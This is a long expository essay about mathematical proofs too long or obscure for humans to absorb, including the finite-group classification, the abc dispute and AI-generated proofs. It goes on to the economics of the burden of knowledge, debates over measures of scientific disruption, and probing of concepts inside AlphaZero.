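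The proof runs to between 10,000 and 15,000 pages, in roughly 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Reading even 10,000 pages at five pages a day would take more than five years. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was finished, but it had a gap. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on the "quasithin" groups, which are small in a technical sense, but had never completed or published them. Mathematicians cited the theorem for two decades before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, with two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages.

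Aschbacher argued in 2005 that a proof of this length is certain to contain errors, but that any one of them is very likely to be easy to repair. His confidence makes sense to someone who knows the subject as he does. In 2015 the journalist Stephen Ornes described in Scientific American how Aschbacher, Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, all near or past retirement age, were trying to write the proof down properly before the people who understood it died. Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon had begun a shorter version in the 1980s, which they expected to fill about 5,000 pages. An expert can learn any part of the classification, but understanding of the whole proof is spread across a group, and it could be lost if the group fails to replace its members.

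A more recent example is the geometric Langlands conjecture, which concerns curved surfaces such as a sphere or the surface of a doughnut. It predicts a correspondence between two very different families of objects that mathematicians attach to these surfaces. People often compare this to describing a sound as either a wave or a list of frequencies. In 2024 nine mathematicians led by Dennis Gaitsgory and Sam Raskin released a proof in five papers totaling more than 800 pages.

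The Langlands proof is much shorter than the classification, but its readers need to know a language called derived algebraic geometry. A textbook on it that Gaitsgory wrote with Nick Rozenblyum is almost a thousand pages long. A hundred people could each check a different part of the classification. Dividing the Langlands proof saves less work, because everyone has to learn much of the same background first.

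### Four colours and a computer

In the four-colour theorem, regions that share a border must have different colours. Most of the strategy behind Appel and Haken's computer proof is easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. Every map has a region with five or fewer neighbours, so look at that region:

1. If it has three neighbours or fewer, shrink it away. The smaller map needs only four colours. Put the region back, and at least one colour is free for it.
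2. If it has four neighbours, they may use all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in order round the region. Start from the red neighbour and follow every chain of red and blue regions. If no chain reaches the blue neighbour, swap red and blue along the way, which frees red. If one does, it fences the green neighbour off from the yellow one, so the same trick works with green and yellow.
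3. If it has five neighbours, one swap may undo another, and the trick can fail.

In 1879 the English barrister Alfred Kempe thought he had dealt with the last case too, and nobody noticed his mistake for eleven years. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a list of larger arrangements of regions, and showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. Their computer then spent over a thousand hours showing that none of them could occur in such a map. In the 1990s another team cut the list to 633 arrangements, still too many to check comfortably by hand.

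The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour proof was not a proof in the traditional sense. He thought a proof had to convince people, be surveyable by mathematicians, and be expressible in formal logic. He accepted that the four-colour proof was convincing and probably formalizable, but no person had surveyed it. Mathematicians who believed the theorem were relying on an experiment with a machine, so their reasons were partly empirical.

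Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who proves many theorems in the usual way and then starts to announce results, saying that the proof is too long to include but he has checked it. The Martians trust him and begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had much the same form.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied that mathematicians survey a proof to make sure it is one, but that surveying isn't part of what a proof is. A computer is also easier to check than Simon, because anyone can rerun the program or write a different one. Tymoczko's distinction still matters for sharing concepts. A person can understand every concept in the four-colour theorem, and why each arrangement matters, without having a single explanation of why four colours are always enough.

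### Twelve referees and a small program

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture tested how well referees could check a long proof that relied on computer programs. Johannes Kepler had claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of the available space than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. Hales announced his proof in 1998, after working with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

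The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof to a panel of twelve referees. After four years, the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that "they have run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the theoretical part of the proof in 2005.

Hales had already decided to have a computer check the entire argument, text as well as calculations. He used proof assistants, programs that accept a proof only if someone writes out each step in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, tests every step against the rules of logic. Hales expected the project to take about 20 years, but he and a large team finished in 2014, after 11 years. Georges Gonthier had completed a similar check of the four-colour theorem in 2005.

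Once a proof has been formally checked, people can know that the theorem is true without reading through the proof. They still have to trust the proof checker's kernel, which can be short enough for one person to read, and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. For "no packing is denser than this one", they can check the statement in an afternoon. But the formal version of Hales's proof is even harder to read than the original, so it adds certainty without adding much understanding.

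### A conjecture about sums

Both kinds of difficulty leave experts agreeing about what the argument is. They have no such agreement about Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, which is about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The radical of the three numbers is the product of the different primes that divide them, each counted once. The quality of the sum compares c with the radical:

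q = log c / log rad(abc)

For 1 + 8 = 9, the only primes are 2 and 3, so the radical is 6. The quality is log 9 / log 6, or about 1.23. Here are some other sums:

| Sum | Primes involved | Radical | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 2, 3, 13 | 78 | 0.59 |
| 5 + 27 = 32 | 2, 3, 5 | 30 | 1.02 |
| 1 + 8 = 9 | 2, 3 | 6 | 1.23 |
| 3 + 125 = 128 | 2, 3, 5 | 30 | 1.43 |
| 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343 | 2, 3, 23, 109 | 15,042 | 1.63 |

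Infinitely many sums have a quality above 1, including 1 + (9^n − 1) = 9^n for every positive whole number n. The middle number is always divisible by 8 but contributes only a single 2 to the radical, and 9^n contributes only a 3, so the radical is at most three-quarters of 9^n − 1. The abc conjecture is that for any threshold above 1, such as 1.01 or 1.3, only finitely many sums have a higher quality.

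If the conjecture is true, large consequences follow from short arguments. Suppose x^n + y^n = z^n, where x, y and z are positive whole numbers with no common factor. The radical is at most xyz, which is less than z^3, so the quality is greater than n/3. For n of 4 or more, that is above 1.33, so the conjecture implies that there are only finitely many solutions. Fermat's Last Theorem is the stronger result that there are none, and Andrew Wiles needed very deep mathematics to prove it.

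### The dispute over Corollary 3.12

Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers on his website in August 2012. They came to more than 500 pages and relied on inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which he had developed himself and which had its own vocabulary. Most other number theorists who started reading the papers got stuck, and workshops in Oxford in 2015 and Kyoto in 2016 didn't help many of them. A small group, largely people who had worked closely with Mochizuki, said they had checked the proof.

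In March 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with him. They then wrote a report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, which objected to Corollary 3.12 in the third of his papers, a step the abc result depends on.

A heavily simplified version shows what they disagree about. Let h be a number that is large when c is large. Mochizuki works with two separate copies of ordinary arithmetic and links them so that an object of size 4h in one corresponds to an object of size h in the other. On a single scale, that would mean 4h = h, which is false unless h is zero. Mochizuki holds that the copies have to stay separate, and that mathematicians can compare the objects if they allow a certain amount of blur, B. The comparison then gives

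4h ≤ h + B, so h ≤ B/3

If B depends mainly on the primes involved, this limits how large c can be for a given radical, which is roughly the abc conjecture.

Scholze and Stix think that keeping the copies separate makes no real difference. They argue that tracking the scales consistently forces the blur to be at least 3h. The inequality then becomes 4h ≤ h + 3h, which is always true and so puts no limit on h. Mochizuki replied that they had treated copies as identical when his argument requires them to be distinct, and had therefore refuted a theory of their own making. Scholze and Stix responded that their simplifications lost nothing relevant, and that he had not shown where his argument depended on the distinction.

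The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal published by Mochizuki's institute. He was its chief editor, though he took no part in the decision to publish them. Publication persuaded few doubters of the proof. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona has tried to find a middle position. He argues that the different versions of arithmetic Mochizuki needs do exist, contrary to Scholze and Stix, but that Mochizuki did not establish this properly. In 2024 Joshi claimed to have completed a proof of abc using his own construction. Mochizuki and Scholze both rejected it, for different reasons.

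In 2025 Mochizuki came out in favour of translating his theory into Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The hard part is writing down exactly how Corollary 3.12 follows from what comes before it, which is what his critics have been asking for. A successful translation would answer them, but a failed one might not settle the dispute, since Mochizuki could blame the translators for misunderstanding him.

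Outsiders can't easily tell whether this dispute involves a concept too difficult for most experts, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an example of one. If Scholze and Stix are right, there is no missing idea to learn. If Mochizuki is right, a few colleagues have learned his concept, but some of the best number theorists in the world could not learn it from five days of conversation.

### What a proof is for

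The American mathematician William Thurston would have seen a problem of understanding here as well as one of verification. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and treat proving theorems as one part of that. He thought people had objected to the four-colour proof mostly because they wanted to understand the theorem, rather than because they doubted it.

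Thurston's evidence came partly from his own career. As a young man he proved striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in the usual concise style. Within a few years people were leaving the subject. Some advised students to avoid it because he was "cleaning it out", and few had absorbed how he thought. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into lectures, widely circulated notes and background that others could build on. He proved fewer theorems himself, but many mathematicians learned to use the ideas.

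Thurston also thought that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, and much less because they check formal steps. Kempe's mistake is a problem for this view because it shows that experts can share an understanding that is wrong. His argument was short and clear, it seemed to explain why the theorem was true, and mathematicians accepted it for over a decade.

Formal checking and understanding can also help each other. In December 2020 Scholze challenged Lean users to check a theorem about "liquid vector spaces", which he and Dustin Clausen had introduced to bring algebraic methods into the study of continuous quantities. He thought the theorem might be his most important, but he was not completely sure of the proof and suspected that few others had gone through the details. Johan Commelin led a group that verified the hardest part in about six months and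 the whole theorem by July 2022.

This became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. As Commelin and the others broke the argument into pieces, they found they could replace one of its more elaborate ingredients with something simpler. Scholze said the work taught him what made his proof succeed, which he had not understood when he issued the challenge. He was available to answer questions throughout, and the team agreed on what most of the steps were, so the experiment is a better guide to what formalization can do for a difficult proof than for a disputed one.

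### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

AI has recently produced far more mathematics than people can absorb. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, containing results from an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

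*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 per cent. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42 per cent, so people must check at least part of the argument for more than 200 problems.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

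Reading the manuscripts has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty in his own field and found only seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, told reporters that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

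AI proofs may be hard to understand partly because of how AI writes. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each proof cited. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and were more likely to diverge from the human ones on complex propositions. The paper also cites earlier findings that AI proofs are wordy and dwell on local details. Bad exposition is a far smaller obstacle than an idea nobody can learn, because someone who understands the proof can rewrite it.

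### Checked, used, understood

The best example of such a rewrite concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the points where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis says that every zero of the relevant kind has a real part (its horizontal coordinate on a graph) of exactly 1/2. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claimed the weaker result that no such zero has a real part greater than 7/8, and another put the limit at 11/12. kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* points out that people had edited the second manuscript for readability. By 22 October Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques had contributed to the argument, believed the argument was correct. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes the proof as unusual among recent AI proofs because human experts had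 unpacked it.

So specialists understood within weeks a weaker theorem that someone had made readable and that used methods they knew. OpenAI's release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. The number theorist Kim told the Financial Times that the result had removed technical difficulties from his own work, but he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). Mathematicians can evidently use a theorem long before they learn anything from its proof, though in this case they would be relying on a result that nobody had yet verified.

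Even a Lean proof may not verify the paper it comes with. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the written argument. Hansen thought the code contained a valid solution, and OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two. Anyone reading the paper to learn why the checked proof worked would have been studying a different proof.

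In late October OpenAI announced that it also had a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces. It kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. Until the proof is released, anyone else who accepts it must take it on trust, as Tymoczko's Martians did.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with its model Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The hypothesis fits in a sentence, so checking that the formal version states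 it correctly is much easier than checking that code matches a long paper.

Hardly anyone doubted that the hypothesis was true, so for most mathematicians the proof will be valuable mainly for its ideas. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, similarly expects people to put OpenAI's results to all sorts of new uses if they come to understand them. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, has started to look for reusable ideas in 38 of the 372 groups of manuscripts, separating apparently new lemmas and constructions from standard tools. Xie calls these judgements of novelty provisional, and extracting an idea doesn't establish that it is correct.

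Alpöge has told other number theorists roughly where his proof comes from. In his announcement, which thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says it descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a simpler relative of the problem. Stepanov's method counts some zeros several times over, and there is no obvious way to do this with whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a very long chain of theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Ana Caraiani, a number theorist at Imperial College London, called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built. Alpöge expects others to simplify it enormously. If they do, most of the 17 million lines will turn out to be unnecessary, and graduate students may be able to learn the idea.

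## The burden of knowledge and the distance from lay understanding

Graduate students have only a few years to learn ideas like Alpöge's, and each generation inherits more results than the one before. Unlike a factory, which can pass to a new owner in a day, knowledge passes on slowly because everyone starts life knowing almost nothing and takes years to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones uses the term "burden of knowledge" for the growing amount that people must learn before they can add to a field.

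### Train longer or know less

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, pictures the knowledge behind a technology such as aircraft as a circle. An inventor learns part of the circle. A larger part gives her more ideas but costs more to learn:

E = (bD)^ε

E is the cost of her education, b is the share of the circle she learns, and D is how much there is to learn in the whole field. The exponent ε sets how steeply the cost rises as she learns more. Putting an idea into practice takes knowledge from the whole circle, so she needs teammates to cover the rest. If everyone learns the same share, the team has 1/b members, rounded up. For example, the microprocessor began with Ted Hoff, who developed the design with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin may have been the only person in the world who did.

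Suppose ε is 1 and an inventor's costs are the years she spends training. The field doubles in size between one generation and the next:

| Inventors | Years to learn the whole field | Years of training | Share learned | Team size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 12 | 6 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Second generation, same training | 24 | 6 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Second generation, same share | 24 | 12 | 1/2 | 2 |
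| Second generation, compromise | 24 | 8 | 1/3 | 3 |

In Jones's model, inventors do best if they spend a fixed fraction of their lifetime income on education. If incomes rise by a third from one generation to the next, the second generation will spend a third more on education, which pays for eight years instead of six. But if the knowledge in their field doubles over the same period, they will know a smaller share of it than the first generation did, despite training longer. They could keep up only if incomes doubled as well.

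### Older inventors and bigger teams

Jones found all three trends in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors became about 6 per cent less likely each decade to change fields between patents, which Jones takes as a sign of specialization.

The ages are the weakest part of the data. Jones found about 55,000 of them by looking up inventors' names and zip codes on a public website of birth dates, so they are not a random sample. Together, the trends are still good evidence that inventors have more to learn than before. People might train longer for many reasons, but if the amount to learn had not grown, the extra years should have made inventors broader, and they became more specialized instead.

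Inventors in different fields started at almost the same age, with an average age at first patent of about 29 in 31 of 36 categories, from furniture to nuclear technology. Average team size varied much more, from 1.41 people for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones explains this by supposing that people avoid fields that demand more education for the same income, so inventors in fields with more to learn specialize more instead of studying longer. A simpler explanation for the similar ages is that people tend to leave university at about the same age whatever they study.

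Scientists also work in larger teams. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a paper in science and engineering rose from 1.9 to 3.5. In mathematics, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 per cent, and expensive equipment can't explain much of that change. Cheaper communication and new customs about whom to list as an author could explain some of the increase. The trend has continued. Nature's *Could small-team science be dying out?* (2026) reports that papers by one or two people are a rapidly shrinking share of the Nature Index, a database of papers in leading journals.

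Scientists have also been doing Nobel-winning work at older ages. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, studied when 525 laureates did their prize-winning work (the count is from Graber, *Age for Nobel-Winning Work Rises*). Among laureates before 1905, about two-thirds had done it before the age of 40 and about a fifth before 30 (Grabmeier, 2011, *Breakthrough scientific discoveries no longer dominated by the very young*). By 2000 hardly anyone did it before 30, and in physics only 19 per cent did it by 40. The early figures are rough because there were few laureates before 1905.

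The burden of knowledge can fall as well as rise. Physicists began doing their prizewinning work at younger ages before the trend reversed, and in the early 1930s people under 40 did more than three-quarters of it. Jones and Weinberg connect this to the arrival of quantum mechanics. Heisenberg, for example, was 23 when he wrote his 1925 paper. Theorists tend to do their best work earlier than experimenters, and a newcomer to quantum theory may also have had less to learn, because much of the older theory of the atom no longer mattered.

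### Are ideas getting harder to find?

If researchers spend longer training and know less of their field, each of them might also achieve less. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper whose Jones is a different economist, Charles Jones, separate growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years, which is continuous growth of roughly 35 per cent a year. Keeping this up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the amount of research that once produced 35 per cent growth now produces less than 2 per cent. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts this decline in research productivity at about 6.8 per cent a year. For the American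 economy as a whole, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to the researchers, as quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2018).

"Productivity" here means percentage growth per researcher. Doubling the transistor count of Intel's first microprocessor meant adding about 2,300 transistors, while doubling a modern chip's means adding billions. Percentages make sense for economists, who usually measure living standards that way, but the figures don't show that a chip designer today discovers less than a designer did in 1971.

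Growth figures don't identify the cause of a slowdown either. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares research to a car using extra fuel, which may be climbing a hill or may have a worn engine. Similarly, scientific institutions could simply be wasting money. Benjamin Jones notes that in his own model, a growing burden of knowledge slows growth in the same way as a shrinking supply of good ideas. The evidence on age and specialization is therefore a better reason to believe in the burden than any growth figure.

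### The dispute over disruption

The burden would grow more slowly if new discoveries kept replacing old ones, because students could skip whatever was out of date. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in the journal Nature that such replacement had become much less common since the middle of the twentieth century. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using the CD index:

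CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper's score depends on what other people published in the five years after it. F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. The score is (F − B)/(F + B + R), so if F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, it is 4/10, or 0.4. A score near 1 suggests that the paper has made earlier work unnecessary, and a score near −1 suggests that people use it alongside that work.

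A paper with no recorded references gets a score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R have to be zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that the original data included about 970,000 papers with this score, but a software bug had left them out of the published charts. They also inspected 100 papers and 100 patents that the databases listed as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them. If databases have more of these gaps for older work, the average score will fall as records improve, even if science stays the same. Most of the decline disappeared without the papers that scored 1.

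Nature published a version of this critique on 12 August 2026, together with a reply. The new title says only that errors "can partially drive" the decline, a weaker claim than in 2024. Most of the critics work at VUB, a university in Brussels. They still say in a VUB statement that almost the entire decline disappears, but they don't claim that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

The original team had defended its finding in a preprint, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025). They left out every paper without references and still found that the average paper's disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also looked up the critics' 100 papers in the database they had used for their own study, which contained 48 of them and had the references for 45. They objected that a fifth of the critics' main sample, including *The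 Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, wasn't research.

According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn’t slowing after all*, the critics say they reconstructed the original analysis and their objection holds there too, while Funk says they reconstructed it improperly. Outsiders can't easily check this because the original database isn't open to everyone. Missing references probably account for some of the decline, but the reply gives good reason to doubt that they account for all of it.

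Longer reference lists also distort the disruption index. When a paper has 50 references instead of 10, later authors are more likely to cite at least one of them, which lowers the paper's score whether or not the paper changed anything. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, reanalysed the data with this in mind and, as The Economist reports, claimed that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object more generally that the index ignores the complicated social reasons why people cite papers.

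Most published studies do find a decline in disruptiveness. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, including a few that use no citations, such as comparisons of car models and recordings of Brazilian dance music. Park, Leahey and Funk helped write the list, and many of the studies use the same index or close variants of it, so they provide much less independent evidence than 105 separate studies would. One study on the list found that the number of highly disruptive papers had stayed about the same for sixty years while the total number of papers grew. In that case, scientists would be replacing old work as often as before but adding far more new work for students to learn.

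### Reading science and trusting it

A layperson who wants to follow research often starts with the abstract, the short summary at the top of a paper. In 2017 Pontus Plavén-Sigray and three colleagues measured the readability of 709,577 abstracts from 123 journals, published between 1881 and 2015. One of their measures was the Flesch Reading Ease score:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

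Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 60, which most teenagers can read. With 28 words per sentence and 2.15 syllables per word, the score is about −3. Abstracts that score below zero are hard to read even for graduates, and their share of all abstracts rose from 14 per cent in 1960 to 22 per cent in 2015.

The formula counts syllables, which are a poor guide to a concept's difficulty. Schoolchildren learn about photosynthesis, but explaining the one-syllable "spin" takes some quantum theory. Plavén-Sigray and his colleagues also found that part of the decline came from words that scientists use in every field, such as "robust" and "underlying". A good editor could replace most of those. The results are better evidence that scientists write badly for outsiders than that their concepts have become harder to learn.

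A clearly written abstract still doesn't let readers check the claim. In his 1985 article *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that scientists often can't check such claims either. One of his examples was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done the whole experiment, so each had to take other people's word for parts of it. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. He also thought laypeople are often more rational when they defer to experts than when they try to judge for themselves.

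Physicists have better grounds than the public for trusting other physicists. They know which colleagues are careful, and they can ask questions and understand the answers. A layperson can see that experts agree but may not know whether they reached their conclusions independently. But a scientist's advantage doesn't extend far beyond their own field, and a particle physicist reading about proteins is close to a layperson.

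Hardwig's argument is about evidence, and people can understand a claim they can't check. Each of the 99 authors could probably have learned any colleague's part of the experiment in a few years, but none had time to learn every part, just as nobody has time to read the whole classification of finite simple groups. The burden of knowledge therefore separates experts from other people mainly because there is so much to learn. None of the evidence for this burden involves a concept that an outsider couldn't learn with enough time and teaching.

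### Compressing what people have to learn

Students also don't have to repeat everything their predecessors did. Kepler spent years working out that Mars moves in an ellipse, and physics students now derive this from Newton's law of gravity in a lecture or two. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electricity and magnetism in 20 equations. Some twenty years later the English engineer Oliver Heaviside rewrote the core of the theory as four equations, using a notation in which one symbol stands for a quantity in all three dimensions. Students can therefore treat as a single chunk what Maxwell had to write as three separate components.

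Teachers can also save time by leaving out the reasons. WCAI's *Burden of Knowledge Demands New Kind of Innovator* (2015) mentions that elementary school children now learn a discovery that got Galileo into trouble with the Inquisition. A child can learn in a minute that the Earth goes round the Sun, but few children could say how anyone found out. Students who derive an elliptical orbit from Newton's law of gravity learn more, because they can check the result and use the method on other problems.

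Jones thinks better teaching, or a scientific revolution that simplifies a subject, could reduce the burden. In the example with two generations, a textbook that cut 24 years of learning to 12 would let the second generation train for as long as the first and know as large a share of the subject. The rising ages suggest that teachers haven't kept up, though people may also stay in training longer because permanent jobs are scarce. Someone has to understand a result thoroughly before they can simplify it, so students get the least help with the newest work.

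### Do AI tools lighten the burden?

AI tools might help researchers find and understand work that they never had time to study. In January 2026 Qianyue Hao and colleagues published an analysis in Nature of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. This could be because AI reduced how much they had to learn, or because ambitious or well-funded scientists adopted AI first. Research that used AI also covered an almost 5 per cent narrower range of topics. Much of this research dates from before chatbots, when scientists used AI mostly to analyse data, so the study can't show much about how well AI helps researchers learn.

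Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied chatbots more directly in the journal Science in December 2025. Researchers who appeared to write with the help of language models produced between 24 and 89 per cent more papers, depending on their field and background. They also cited more varied work, including more books and more papers that few others had cited. The models may have helped them look beyond their specialties, although people can cite a book without learning much from it. The extra papers also give everyone else more to read, a problem mathematicians faced when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once.

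Laypeople can ask a chatbot to explain a paper they can't follow. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts. The AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to make a finding sound more general than it was, for example by turning a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients everywhere. Newer models may well do better, but someone who needs the summary because the paper is too difficult is unlikely to notice when it overstates a finding.

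## What game-playing AI shows about concepts beyond the experts

Human experts don't live long enough to show where another few centuries of learning would lead. Game-playing programs can, at least within one game. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without using any human games. In chess, the original version played 44 million games in nine hours. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play that many.

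AlphaZero, like the other systems in this section, is not brain-like. It combines a neural network, which estimates who will win and which moves look promising, with a search that uses these estimates to explore far more lines of play than a person could. The network learns to predict the results of its games and the moves that the search picks. Its input always includes the whole board, its only reward is the result of the game, and it stops learning when training ends. AlphaZero is therefore evidence of what very long practice at one game can do to a learner's concepts, but only indirect evidence about a machine that learned as people do.

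### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. The network passes each position through 20 layers in turn, and each layer produces 16,384 numbers called activations. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Some of the rules came from Stockfish 8, a conventional program whose developers had written human chess knowledge into formulas. McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116.

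For each concept, the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept's value from a weighted sum of activations. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, tested them on other positions, and repeated this for every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. A probe that is always right scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that the probe for Stockfish's overall judgement of a position scored above 0.75 at the tenth layer after 64,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps.

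The concepts became important in roughly the order in which a chess teacher might introduce them:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | The number of pieces and control of space began to affect AlphaZero's evaluations |
| 8,000 onwards | King safety, threats and freedom of movement began to count a little |
| About 32,000 | Probes for many concepts improved rapidly, and the subtler concepts began to count for much more |
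| 25,000 to 60,000 | AlphaZero adopted standard opening moves |
| 128,000 | The values of the pieces settled close to those in textbooks |

AlphaZero's openings developed differently from those of human players, though. It began with all first moves about equally likely and gradually narrowed them down, while people overwhelmingly began with the same pawn move for centuries and then branched out. Separate training runs also ended up favouring different moves. At one point in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, AlphaZero gave one reply a 93 per cent probability after one training run and less than 6 per cent after another. Grandmasters consider that reply and its main rival about equally good.

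A probe can show that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the concept. The match with human concepts did not always improve as AlphaZero got stronger. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations, then harder. AlphaZero may have gone beyond the human idea of a threat, or it may just weigh threats differently from Stockfish's formula, which few grandmasters would accept as a definition. Most probes also stopped improving by about the tenth layer, so the later layers must be doing something else, such as choosing a move or computing concepts that were not probed.

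### Extracting a new concept

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's later layers for concepts that people might not have. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training, one somewhat stronger, chose different moves. These positions probably involve something AlphaZero learned late.

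For each position, the search gives the line of play AlphaZero chose and some worse lines it rejected. Suppose activation A is 5, 6 and 8 over the first three positions of the chosen line, and 4, 4 and 3 over those of a rejected line. Activation B is 2, 7 and 1 on the chosen line, and 3, 5 and 4 on the rejected one. Only A is higher on the chosen line at every step, so A may reflect the reason for the choice. Schut and colleagues looked for a way to weight the activations so that their weighted sum was at least as high throughout the chosen line as in the rejected ones. They preferred solutions that used few activations. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the researchers treated each such direction as a candidate concept.

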